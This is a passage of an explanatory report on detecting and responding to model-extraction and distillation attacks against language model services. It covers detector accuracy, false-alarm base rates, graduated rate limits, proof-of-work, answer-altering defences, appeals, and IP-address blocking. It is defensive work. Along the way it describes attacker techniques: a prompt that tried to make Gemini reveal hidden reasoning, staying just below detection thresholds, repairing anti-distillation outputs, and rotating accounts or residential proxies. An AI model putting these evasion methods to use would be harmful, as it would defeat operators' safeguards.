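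The detector is more vulnerable to errors in the benign collection. When attack queries made up 1% of the collection, detection of windows with a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of benign windows and almost none of the windows with a 5% attack share, because the latter now matched the collection. An operator who uses last month's traffic as the benign collection therefore needs some confidence that nobody was extracting data that month.

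### PRADA and SEAT

Earlier detectors addressed the theft of image classifiers. PRADA, published in 2019, measures how far each query lies from its nearest neighbour among the account's other queries, and checks whether those distances follow a bell curve. SEAT, from 2021, counts pairs of very similar queries within an account, assuming that attackers send many slightly altered copies of the same image. The original papers reported that PRADA caught every attack without a false positive and that SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts.

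In their original forms, PRADA and SEAT did not work on text because they flagged attackers and benign users at similar rates. Liu, Guo and Dong found that PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers.

The researchers then adapted both methods to use the same embeddings, benign data and windows as the MMD detector. They also made the methods flag deviations in either direction, since extraction queries can be either more or less similar to one another than normal queries are. This change alone raised SEAT's average detection rate from 33.9% to 78.2%, though its false positives also rose.

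| Detector | Benign windows flagged | 5% attack share | 10% attack share | Pure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The team that developed a new detector also chose how to adapt the older methods it was compared with, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But the gaps are large, and the adapted PRADA and SEAT did worse than MMD on both false positives and diluted attacks. Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD did, but it also flagged one benign window in seven.

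### How far to trust the 0.3%

The false positive rate comes from 2,100 benign windows, of which the detector flagged about six. All 2,100 are random samples from the same datasets that supplied the benign collection. If the collection consisted of film reviews, so did the benign test window. Real customers differ far more from one another, and their queries change from week to week.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried the MMD test on real ChatGPT conversations, pooling each week's traffic from many users. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the actual rate was 11.6%. This figure does not replace the 0.3%, because pooled traffic differs from one account's, but it shows how far the false alarm rate can exceed its target when traffic changes over time.

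Khilar also explains why a large number of test windows can give false confidence. Another detector in the same study raised no false alarms in 960 windows. If those windows were independent, the true false-alarm rate would very likely be below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week are much alike. Counting each week as one independent observation, Khilar can conclude only that the rate is below about 12%. The same reasoning applies to 2,100 windows drawn from eight datasets.

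### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if the 0.3% false-positive rate is accurate, most flags may be false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose an operator checks one million windows, of which 100 contain an attack, and the detector catches all 100. It also flags 0.3% of the other 999,900, which is about 3,000. About 3% of the roughly 3,100 flags are then correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of windows contains an attack, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and the false positive rate is $f$, then the share of flags that are correct is

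$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$. If 10,000 of the million windows contained attacks, 77% of the same detector's flags would be correct. With 100 attacks and the 14.2% false positive rate of Mahalanobis distance, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. Operators do not publish the true share of attacks. Lee assumes that between 0.01% and 5% of transactions are malicious, and the example above uses the lowest value.

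If 100 windows in a million contained attacks, the false positive rate would have to be 0.01% for half the flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 independent benign windows with no false alarms.

An operator may also struggle to tell how often its flags are correct. In Lee's simulation, a detector scored 0.993 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and coverage when Lee checked it against the true labels. The same detector scored 0.313 against the incomplete and delayed labels that a real security team would have. Some of its apparent false alarms were attackers whom the team had never identified.

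These figures are a strong argument against automatic bans. If every window in the example belonged to a different customer, an operator who banned on each flag would cut off about 30 innocent customers for every attacker. Reviewing all 3,100 flags by hand is feasible, but at ten minutes each it would take more than 500 hours. OWASP recommends matching the response to the certainty of the detection, and accepts that logging alone may be enough when the evidence is weak. Liu, Guo and Dong call for human review of enforcement decisions and a way for users to appeal. A temporary, moderate reduction in the rate limit is easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban, because the operator can reverse it before a mistake does much harm.

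Operators can also require a second sign of extraction before acting. Suppose a timing check flags every attacker and 1% of innocent customers. If its errors were independent of the MMD detector's, requiring both flags would cut the false alarms from 3,000 to 30, and 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A nightly program that summarises insurance claims runs at a steady pace, uses one template and covers one narrow subject, so several checks could flag it for the same underlying reason.

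### Why heavy users attract flags

Heavy users are checked more often because they fill more windows. If each window carried an independent 0.3% risk of a false positive, a customer who fills 100 windows a month would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag that month. The risk is probably very uneven, however. A customer whose work resembles the benign collection may never be flagged, while a company translating Icelandic court records may be flagged every time.

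Evaluators, who test models professionally or before buying one, are especially hard to distinguish from distillers. An evaluator may send thousands of questions in one template, spread evenly over a subject, and ask the model to show its working so that someone can check it. Khilar simulated benign groups of three or ten accounts that sent questions from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Khilar's detector, which looks for unusually similar groups of accounts, flagged these evaluations in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation. Khilar concludes that the detector detects "topic shift, not extraction".

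Traffic from researchers and batch customers can resemble extraction. Lee notes that a genuine researcher can look like a distillation attacker, and OWASP says the same of systematic testing. A researcher studying how a model reasons has to ask for its reasoning. A company that labels a million product reviews sends the same instructions a million times, and may have the operator's permission to train a small model on the results.

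An evaluator scores the model's answers, while a distiller trains another model on them. Both do this on their own computers after sending their last query, so the operator usually needs information from outside the traffic to tell them apart, such as who the customer is, what it has agreed to, and how it explains the work when asked.

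## Tightening the limit for a suspected entity

An operator who suspects an account of data extraction often cannot confirm or rule it out quickly, because the customer may take days to explain its work. Meanwhile, the account keeps sending queries. The operator can lower the account's rate limit or choose from several milder and harsher responses.

### From a suspicion score to a response

An operator can convert a detector's score into a probability by grouping past flags by score and having analysts review a sample from each group. If 6 of 200 reviewed accounts in a group are extracting data, a new account with a similar score has roughly a 3% chance of doing the same. The estimate will be too low if the analysts missed some attackers.

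OWASP tells operators to weigh the certainty of the detection, the type of threat and the potential impact when choosing a response. When confidence is high, OWASP suggests stopping the activity immediately. It also advises operators to write down in advance which responses software may carry out alone and which need a person.

OWASP gives no percentages, so operators have to work out their own. Let $p$ be the probability that the account is extracting data. Compared with a milder step, a stricter one does additional harm $\Delta C$ to an innocent customer and prevents additional loss $\Delta L$ if the customer is an attacker. The stricter step is worthwhile when $p\,\Delta L > (1-p)\,\Delta C$, or

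$$p > \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C + \Delta L}.$$

The table applies this rule to five steps. All the costs are invented, on a scale where a completed extraction costs the operator 100.

| Step | Harm if the customer is innocent | Loss if the customer is an attacker | Confidence needed | How the operator reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and watch | 0 | 100 | None | Ends the extra monitoring |
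| Slow requests | 1 | 50 | 2% | Lets the restriction expire |
| Cap output tokens | 3 | 30 | 9% | Raises the cap in stages |
| Require verification | 8 | 15 | 25% | Restores access once the customer passes |
| Suspend | 53 | 0 | 75% | Reinstates the account after a review |

For example, suspending a customer instead of requiring verification adds 45 units of harm if the customer is innocent and prevents 15 more units of loss if the customer is extracting data, so the threshold is 45/(45 + 15), or 75%. A 3% chance of extraction would justify slowing an account but not capping its tokens. If the data were patients' records and every loss were ten times as large, the threshold for suspension would fall to 23%.

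The token cap comes after the request limit because an attacker limited to fewer requests can still ask for longer answers. Verification can mean a second login factor or an identity check. OWASP recommends both to make extra accounts harder to create. A registered company can pass an identity check and still be harvesting answers, so the check mainly gives the operator the name of someone to question.

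Restrictions that expire automatically are less likely to outlast the suspicion behind them. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that controls a company's spending on AI models with two kinds of automatic restriction. The gateway rechecks a "block" at every request, so the block lifts when the next budget period begins. A "pause" lasts for a fixed time and can occur only once per rule in each period, so a user who returns hours later does not face a second penalty. The gateway enforces budgets and does not look for extraction, but an operator could make limits on suspected entities expire in the same way.

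Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends setting criteria in advance for entering and leaving each stage of a response, with a watch period after each stage. For a slowed account, the exit criterion might be two weeks without another flag, or an explanation that an analyst has checked.

### Choosing the new limit

Suppose, in an invented example, that an attacker needs 100,000 answers and sends 1,000 queries an hour. The operator notices after 20 hours. The loss before detection is the query rate multiplied by the delay, or 20,000 answers, which leaves $Q' = 80{,}000$ queries to go. To hold the attacker off for a time $H$ of 30 days, the operator sets the limit at

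$$r = \frac{Q'}{H} = \frac{80{,}000}{30 \times 24} \approx 111 \text{ queries an hour}.$$

If the operator uses a token bucket, the bucket should start empty, or the attacker gets a free burst on top of this.

The operator then compares the result with what ordinary users need. If the user at the 99th percentile sends 40 queries an hour, a limit of 111 would leave at least 99% of users unaffected, even if the operator applied it to them by mistake. But detectors flag heavy users more often, so the flagged customer's own history is a better comparison. A translation company that normally sends 600 queries an hour would lose more than 80% of them.

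A longer delay requires a stricter limit. Delaying the same attacker for 90 days would require a limit of 37 queries an hour, which is below the 99th percentile. $H$ should therefore be the time the operator needs to do something specific, such as correcting permissions or finishing an investigation.

Each hour before detection gives the attacker as many answers as nine hours under the new limit, so late detection requires a much lower limit. If the operator noticed after 96 hours instead of 20, the attacker would need only 4,000 more answers, and delaying it by 30 days would require a limit of under six queries an hour. After 100 hours, the attacker would already have all the answers it needed.

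$Q'$ is the hardest quantity to estimate. The operator has the most information in the case of document extraction, because the log shows which documents the system has fetched for the account and the operator knows how many are in the store. For memorised text, the operator can look at published attacks or run its own tests, as OWASP suggests.

Harvesting has no obvious end. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker's query budget, the total number of requests, from its data budget, the number of different prompts. If an account is working through a public set of 5,000 mathematics questions and has sent 2,000 of them, then 3,000 is a reasonable first estimate of $Q'$. That estimate could be several times too low, because the attacker may want more than one answer to each question.

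It is also unclear how much a harvester gains from more answers. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried four extraction methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, using answers from a large Llama model to train a smaller one. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 raised the smaller model's average test score by 0.6 percentage points with one method and lowered it by 0.2 to 5.4 points with the other three. The smaller model was already a capable chatbot before training, so it may have had little to gain from any number of answers. Still, limiting a harvester to a tenth of the planned answers may not reduce the benefit proportionally.

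An error in estimating $Q'$ changes the delay in proportion. If the attacker in the example needed only 20,000 more answers, a limit of 111 an hour would delay it for seven and a half days instead of 30. If it needed 320,000, the delay would be 120 days, and the operator could have set a limit four times as high. Overestimating $Q'$ therefore lets an attacker finish collecting data too soon, while an underestimate needlessly restricts a customer who may be innocent. An operator can start with a low estimate, which gives a strict limit, and revise it every few days as the log grows.

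### Attackers who adapt to the limit

An attacker may learn a fixed threshold from experience and stay just below it. Suppose the operator investigates any account that sends more than 100 queries an hour. An account sending 99 an hour, day and night, would collect 80,000 answers in 34 days without triggering an investigation.

A cumulative budget helps because few people work 24 hours a day. A user who sends 40 queries an hour for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, uses about 7,000 a month. A monthly budget of 10,000 would not affect that user, but would lengthen the extraction from 34 days to eight months. Some providers already combine limits over short and long periods. OpenAI sets limits both by the minute and by the day, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use.

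*Big Bird* (2025), a design for limiting how much websites can learn about a browser's user, rejects using only tight short-term limits. These would stop sudden surges, but they would also harm small advertisers, who may legitimately use their allowance in bursts. The paper also treats the number of calls as a poor measure of lost privacy, because some calls reveal nothing and others reveal a lot.

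Some types of language model query are more useful to an attacker than others, which is a reason to set limits by query type. An operator could restrict a suspected account to 20 document searches an hour and leave its limits on other queries unchanged. An innocent customer could then continue most of its work, and an attacker could make fewer of the queries it most wanted.

Restoring access slowly also matters. Suppose that after one quiet day the operator restores the attacker's full limit of 1,000 queries an hour, and again takes 20 hours to notice the extraction. If this cycle repeated, the attacker would collect its remaining 80,000 answers in about a week. If the operator instead doubled the limit every week and kept monitoring the account, it would have time to notice that the account always used its full allowance.

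None of these measures helps if the detector never flags the account. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three detectors, MMD, SEAT and PRADA, on batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from an extraction method called QEDKS, which builds its queries from templates and follow-up questions, while PRADA flagged none. With SeqKD, whose queries came mostly from real chatbot conversations, MMD flagged none of the 20 batches, and SEAT and PRADA flagged one each. The researchers tested for false alarms on only four benign batches, of which PRADA flagged one. That is too few batches to reliably estimate how often innocent customers would face restrictions.

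### Calibrated proof of work

Another approach removes the fixed threshold and makes each query more expensive as an account learns more. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed making users' computers solve a puzzle before they receive an answer:

1. The operator trains many separate models on its own data and has them vote on each query. If they agree, the answer reveals little about the training data. If they split, it reveals more.
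2. The software adds this cost to the account's running total and compares the total with what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. The larger the difference, the harder the puzzle. The user's computer must find a piece of text which, added to one supplied by the server, produces a code beginning with $k$ zeros. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work.
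4. The server checks the solution in a single step and releases the answer.

The researchers tested the method on image classifiers. The table gives their results for a model that recognises handwritten digits, with 99.4% accuracy.

| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digit images | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
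| Unrelated photographs (Knockoff attack) | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5 hours 55 minutes | 98.7% |
| Synthetic images (DataFree attack) | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
| Digit images, with further unlabelled ones (MixMatch attack) | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

The puzzles made the Knockoff attack almost 300 times slower and delayed an ordinary user by ten seconds. But the MixMatch attack produced the most accurate copy, and the puzzles delayed it by only eight seconds. An attacker with the right kind of images looks like an ordinary user and faces about the same delay. The same is often true of people who extract data from language models, because their prompts resemble those of paying customers.

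Applying the method to a language model would also be difficult. The operator needed 250 extra models to estimate how much information queries about digits revealed, and their votes were easy to count because there are only ten digits. Training 250 large language models would be far too expensive, and their votes would be harder to count because two models can give the same answer in different words. Customers with older, slower computers also need longer to solve the puzzles.

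Each account has its own running total, so a new account starts with easy puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately to prevent this, but left the idea for future work. None of the ten defences that Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 uses proof of work.

### Slowing, blocking or watching

An operator that has found a likely attacker has to weigh the answers it would lose against the evidence it could gain. In the running example, the attacker would collect 24,000 answers over another day if left alone, about 2,700 if slowed, and none if blocked.

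Blocking the account prevents the most loss from it, but also alerts the attacker. It also ends the queries, which could have shown the operator what the attacker wanted and which other accounts the attacker controlled. If the attacker opened a replacement account within an hour and the operator again took 20 hours to notice, the attacker would average about 950 answers an hour, only slightly fewer than before.

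Slowing a suspected entity lets the operator keep collecting some evidence. It is less conspicuous than a block because ordinary customers also run into rate limits, although an attacker sending 1,000 queries an hour would presumably notice a drop to 111. But extraction continues. The calculation of $Q'/H$ assumes the loss occurs when the attacker finishes, which is reasonable when the attacker needs a large set of answers to train a model. When each query exposes another customer's email, 111 queries an hour may mean 111 more emails an hour. In that case, the operator should block the account or take the emails offline.

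Watching a suspected entity without restricting it is hard to justify unless the operator expects to learn something specific, such as which accounts are working together, and has decided when to stop watching. Microsoft recommends containing an incident before investigating it, and says a team should be able to carry out at least one containment measure within an hour of declaring an incident, even without knowing the cause. It also regards blocklists as an early measure, to be followed by a fix at the source.

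When an account is suspected of harvesting, slowing it while analysts investigate seems the best default. This prevents almost 90% of the loss that would occur if they only watched the account, and it is easier to undo than a block.

### Altering the answers

An operator can also let the queries through but make the answers less useful to an attacker. Google used a form of this against a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which it reported in February 2026. Gemini normally shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one attack that tried to obtain the full text by instructing Gemini to keep its reasoning in the same language as the user's input. Google says it protected the reasoning.

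Google does not say how much the attacker obtained, including how many of the prompts received ordinary answers, which are also useful for training. It mentions defences that "can degrade student model performance" (a student is a model trained on another model's answers), but does not explain how they work or say whether it used them in this case.

Such defences have had modest results in public tests. Three of the ten defences in Liu, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark alter the text of answers. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) favours words that it predicts will harm a student model's training. DOGe retrains part of the original model for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before releasing it. The researchers trained students on 1,000 answers from a large Qwen model, using three extraction methods. The table gives the students' average scores on six tests.

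| Extraction method | Unaltered answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD, which trains directly on the answers | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA, which also compares them with the student's own answers | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS, which adds follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

The largest reduction was 3.5 percentage points, and in two cases the student did slightly better with altered answers. Differences of half a point may be due to chance. An operator that relied on one of these defences instead of a rate limit would therefore take a considerable risk, especially since it cannot choose the attacker's method.

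The attacker can also repair altered answers. Libon and colleagues found that ADS often produced repetitive passages, and that deleting them before training significantly improved the student. The deletion required no extra queries, so a rate limit would not have prevented it. ADS also gives legitimate users less accurate answers. In the settings Libon and colleagues studied, reducing the student's accuracy by about 40% meant reducing the original model's by 20%.

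An operator can limit that drawback by altering answers only for suspected accounts. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as an intermediate step between full access and a ban. Its method applies to services that return a score for each possible answer, such as each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. The method adds random noise to the scores, and the operator chooses how accurate the results should remain.

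In one test, Wang and colleagues trained three small language models on a larger model's scores for 12,042 questions. With accurate scores, the small models improved by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. When noise reduced the larger model's accuracy to about three quarters of its normal level, the smallest model still gained 2.3 points, and the other two ended slightly worse than they started.

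Noise and rate limits work well together. In a test with images, an attacker could cancel most of the noise by sending each query 16 times and averaging the results, but a rate limit would make this take 16 times as long as sending each query once. The method needs a service that returns scores, and Wang and colleagues leave extending it to ordinary written answers for future work.

The remaining four defences in the benchmark are meant to prove copying afterwards. Three hide signals in the answers, but these did not reliably survive the student's training. The fourth, DuFFin, scores how closely a model's answers match the original's. It scored an unrelated model higher than a copied one in ten of twelve comparisons. An operator who lets extraction continue in the hope of proving it later should not count on these methods.

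### Wrongful restrictions and appeals

Altered answers are arguably worse for an innocent customer than a lower rate limit. A slowed customer receives an error message and can complain, but one who receives subtly wrong answers may unknowingly pass them on to others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could degrade results for misclassified customers. They want operators to keep it out of safety-critical services, check whether the detector burdens some groups more than others, and provide a way to appeal. But customers can appeal only if they know about the restriction.

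Even an ordinary rate limit can be dangerous in some services. OWASP makes exceptions for emergency dispatch, medical triage and security systems that must analyse all traffic. The operator could agree on a contact person with such a customer in advance and call that person before imposing any limit.

An appeal should quickly reach someone who can see the evidence and lift the restriction. If a review takes three weeks, most of a 30-day limit has passed by the time the customer wins. The notice to the customer can state what the limit is, when it expires and how to challenge it without revealing which pattern triggered the detector.

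An operator can't work out what share of its suspensions were wrong from counts of bans and appeals alone. Suppose it suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 customers appeal and 20 succeed. The operator has reversed 2% of its suspensions and granted 40% of the appeals, but some innocent customers will have moved to a competitor without appealing, and some attackers may have won their appeals. To estimate the error rate, the operator would have to review a random sample of all 1,000 suspensions, including those nobody appealed.

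## Blocking IP addresses and the people who share them

A suspended customer can register again within minutes, often over the same internet connection. To prevent this, or to protect a chat page that needs no login, an operator can refuse every request from the offending IP address. The block takes effect immediately, and the operator doesn't need to know who is using the address. But many addresses are shared, so a block can shut out people who did nothing wrong, and many attackers can avoid it by switching to another address.

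### How an address block works

Every request carries the IP address it came from so that the server can reply. The operator's firewall drops the request if this address is on a blocklist. Some operators leave this job to a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that receives traffic for many websites and passes it on. In both cases, a blocked request never reaches the model, so refusing it takes almost no computing. Ramanathan (2020) points out in *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection* that equipment can check addresses at the full speed of the connection, which makes blocklists useful as an emergency response to a new or very large attack. An operator can also check the address later, inside its own application. This takes more computing, but by then the operator knows which account sent the request and can exempt customers it trusts.

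A block can cover a single address, a prefix or a whole network. A prefix is a range of addresses that begin with the same bits. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, uses 32-bit addresses, and a /24 is a range whose addresses share their first 24 bits. A prefix of length $n$ contains $2^{32-n}$ addresses, so a /24 contains 256 and a /16 contains 65,536. The widest block covers an autonomous system, a network under one organisation's control. If that organisation is a national internet provider, the block may affect millions of households.

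Operators compile blocklists from their own logs, download public ones or buy them. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, surveyed 65 network operators and found that 85% used outside lists, on average two paid and ten public ones. They also found that 59% blocked traffic directly based on a list, while 35% fed the lists into a wider threat intelligence system. APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an article about the same survey, *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), which reports that 70% typically used a list they had curated themselves.

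Public blocklists mostly record IP addresses used for spam, denial-of-service attacks, password guessing and malware. If a listed address starts sending questions to a language model, the operator learns that somebody probably used it recently for something like spam. That is weak evidence of data extraction, so the operator's own logs are a better basis for a block.

Entries also need an expiry date. Ramanathan and colleagues followed 151 public lists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020 and found that the lists dropped an address after nine days on average. Only 42% of addresses were removed within two days.

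### Many people behind one address

IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, and by the early 2010s the regional registries had handed out nearly all of them. Internet providers that kept gaining customers had to make several customers share one address.

A home router lets all the devices in a house share one public IP address. Each phone and laptop has a private address that is meaningless outside the house. The router replaces it with the public address on every outgoing request and records a port number so that it can send the answer to the right device. This is called network address translation (NAT). In carrier-grade NAT, the internet provider repeats the step for many households, so hundreds or thousands of people reach a server from the same address. The provider does this in its own network, usually without subscribers knowing.

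Offices and universities often send all their traffic through one gateway, so the people there also share an IP address. Users of a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through the VPN company's servers, share a small set of addresses too, but they chose the service.

People can also share an address one after another. Many providers lend a subscriber an address for a short time and then return it to a pool. APNIC's *Measuring IPv6* (2020) traces this practice back to dial-up modems. If an operator blocks an attacker's address for a month and the provider reassigns it the next day, the block affects an unrelated subscriber for the remaining 29 days.

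Suppose an operator blocks 1,000 addresses, and an attacker really did use every one of them. 5% of the addresses are gateways, each with 200 innocent customers behind it:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 200 = 10{,}000 \text{ customers lose access.}$$

The operator's detector flagged only attacking addresses, so its false positive rate counted in addresses is zero, but the block shuts out ten innocent customers for every attacking address. If the operator could recognise the 50 gateways and exempt them, it would still block 95% of the attacking addresses and spare all 10,000 customers.

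### How often lists include shared addresses

Ramanathan and colleagues looked for reused addresses among the 2.2 million on the 151 lists. They wrote a program that contacted users of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and counted an address as shared if two or more users answered from it at the same time through different ports. They identified addresses that pass from one subscriber to the next using logs from RIPE Atlas, a project with thousands of small measuring devices in people's homes. If a device's address changed about once a day or more often, they treated the whole surrounding /24 as reassigned.

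One study found 29,700 blocklisted addresses that were shared by several users at once and 22,700 in reassigned ranges. About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one shared address, and 53% at least one reassigned address. Reassigned addresses stayed on the lists for three days on average, and shared ones for ten.

The two groups make up only about 1.3% and 1.0% of all the listed addresses, but both counts are minimums because the BitTorrent program could not detect anyone who doesn't use BitTorrent, and the measuring devices are mostly in Europe and North America. The program found only two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses and 78 at the busiest, and these counts are also minimums because it missed people who don't use BitTorrent. Ramanathan and colleagues found that some reused addresses stayed on a list for 44 days, the full length of their longer observation period, so the true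 maximum may be higher. The address with 78 users was not necessarily one of those listed for 44 days.

Facebook can count logged-in users directly, and its figures are much worse. Li and Freeman (2020), in *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, took random samples of 0.1% of Facebook's traffic in April 2020 and compared ordinary users with accounts Facebook had identified as abusive. Only a third of IPv4 addresses had a single user in a day. Of the IPv4 addresses with at least one abusive account, 73% also had more than ten ordinary users that day, and 3.4% had none. One address in the sample had 830,000 users in a week.

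A language model service has fewer customers than Facebook, so fewer of them will share any one address. Even so, the 5% in the example above may well be too low for IPv4.

### Unequal rate limits

A rate limit on each IP address causes the same problem in a milder form. If the limit is 60 requests a minute and 200 people behind a gateway each send one request every two minutes, together they send 100 a minute and exceed the limit, even if none of them is an attacker. The operator could raise the limit to 12,000 a minute to allow 60 for each person, but then one attacker behind the gateway could use most of that allowance.

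Cloudflare has measured how often this happens to people behind carrier-grade NAT. In October 2025 its researchers Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, described a system for recognising such addresses. They first needed examples whose type they knew:

1. They traced the route that traffic takes from over 9,000 RIPE Atlas devices. If a route passed through an address range reserved for carrier-grade NAT before reaching the public internet, the device was probably behind one.
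2. They searched the names that providers give their addresses for giveaways such as "cgnat".
3. They collected VPN and proxy addresses from public directories and by subscribing to VPN services.

This gave them more than 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 addresses that belonged to single subscribers. They then trained a classifier on features such as the variety of browsers at an address and the number of unrelated websites its users visit. Variety is more informative than volume because one busy machine can send many similar requests. The classifier correctly labeled 98% of addresses from ranges it had not seen in training. Most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as carrier-grade NAT.

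Cloudflare's customers, who set their own rules, rate limited carrier-grade NAT addresses three times as often as others. The traffic doesn't justify this. Cloudflare scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot. On average, it labelled 7% of requests from carrier-grade NAT addresses as bots, compared with 13.1% from other addresses, though the medians were almost equal, at 4.8% and 4.7%. Giotsas and Fayed think the likely cause of the extra rate limiting is that many people share each address. The threefold difference understates the inequality between people, because it compares addresses and more people share each carrier-grade NAT address.

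The burden falls mainly on poorer countries. Decades ago, registries gave the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses to organisations in North America and Europe, and countries that came online later have fewer addresses per person. Giotsas and Fayed found that much of Africa and Central and Southeast Asia relies on carrier-grade NAT, and that African providers put more clients behind each address. A student in Nairobi who uses a chatbot over a mobile network is therefore more likely than a student in Toronto to hit a rate limit because of other people's requests.

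People blocked because they share an IP address can do little about it. According to APNIC's article on blocklists, Cloudflare advised blocked users to get a new address by resetting their device or asking their provider, but some users can't do this or can't afford to.

### Counting IPv6 by prefix

IPv6, the newer addressing system, has the opposite problem, because one subscriber can have many addresses. IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, enough for a provider to give each subscriber a whole range. The last 64 bits normally identify a device within one local network, so even a small home network has a /64, which contains $2^{64}$ addresses, about four billion times as many as all of IPv4. Phones and laptops regularly replace the last 64 bits with new random ones to make their owners harder to track.

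Giving each IPv6 address its own allowance of requests puts almost no limit on a subscriber, who can use many addresses. A laptop with default settings may switch to a new address every day, and so get a new allowance, without its owner intending it. Operators therefore count requests by prefix, so that all the addresses in a /64, for example, share one allowance.

The prefix length determines how many people share the allowance. Li and Freeman found that 95% of full IPv6 addresses had a single user over a week. That fell to 41% for /64 prefixes, because families and offices tend to share one, and to 34% at /48 and 16% at /44. The figure for IPv4 addresses was 23%. Counting by /64 therefore groups fewer strangers together than counting by IPv4 address, and Li and Freeman conclude that operators can set tighter limits for /64 prefixes.

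Li and Freeman also simulated blocking addresses that had abusive accounts on one day and measured the effect on the next. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of the next day's abusive accounts that the block would have caught, and the second is the share of innocent users it would have shut out.

| What the operator blocks | If any account there was abusive | If more than 10% were abusive |
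|---|---|---|
| IPv4 address | 65.8% caught, 27.1% of innocent users blocked | 9.7% caught, 0.16% blocked |
| IPv6 /64 prefix | 21.2% caught, 0.9% blocked | 19.8% caught, 0.2% blocked |
| Full IPv6 address | 14.3% caught, 0.9% blocked | 13.0% caught, 0.01% blocked |

Blocking every IPv4 address that had an abusive account would have cut off more than a quarter of innocent users. The stricter rule would have cut off only 0.16% of them, but that is still 1.6 million people on a service with a billion users, and the rule misses nine in ten abusive accounts. IPv6 blocks are more precise, but even the IPv6 rule that catches the most abusive accounts misses almost four in five, because most of those accounts have moved to a new address or prefix by the next day.

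Blocking /64 prefixes usually catches more abusive accounts than blocking full addresses, but it also blocks more innocent users, so the choice depends on how many mistakes the operator will accept. If the operator blocks only where every account was abusive, full addresses do better on both measures. They catch 7.6% of abusive accounts and block 0.0009% of innocent users, compared with 4.2% and 0.01% for /64 prefixes. This is probably because a /64 with only abusive accounts one day often has an ordinary user the next.

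Some IPv6 ranges are crowded too. Li and Freeman found 39 /64 prefixes with more than a million users each, and the mobile network of the American company AT&T had 96% of the individual IPv6 addresses with more than 10,000 users. These ranges are few and follow recognisable patterns, so an operator can list them in advance and treat them differently. Crowded IPv4 addresses are more scattered, spread over 1,568 networks.

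These results come from one week at Facebook in 2020, when about a third of its users connected over IPv6. Facebook was also removing most abusive accounts within a day, which may have made attackers change addresses faster. Someone quietly collecting answers from a language model for a month might keep the same address much longer, and a block would then catch more than the table suggests.

### Residential proxies

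Some attackers use residential proxy services, which relay traffic through home internet connections, so each request can reach a website from a different household's IP address. These services need software on a device in each home. Some owners install it in return for payment, but many don't know they have it, because it came hidden in an app or preinstalled on a cheap television box. *Inside Residential IP Proxies*, by Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard, studies two large sets of connections made through such services and names web scraping, the automated copying of websites, as one of the services' main uses.

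The networks are very large, although their exact size is hard to establish. IPIDEA, one of the biggest, advertised 6.1 million addresses updated daily and 69,000 new ones a day, according to The Hacker News (2026). IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* counted 44.7 million IPv4 addresses across IPIDEA's brands from the third quarter of 2025 onwards. IPinfo has an interest in the subject because it sells data about IP addresses. The two figures needn't conflict, since one device can use many addresses over time. A television box whose internet provider gives it a new address every day adds 30 addresses a month to the count. The same report found that 46% of all residential proxy addresses appeared in several providers' pools at once.

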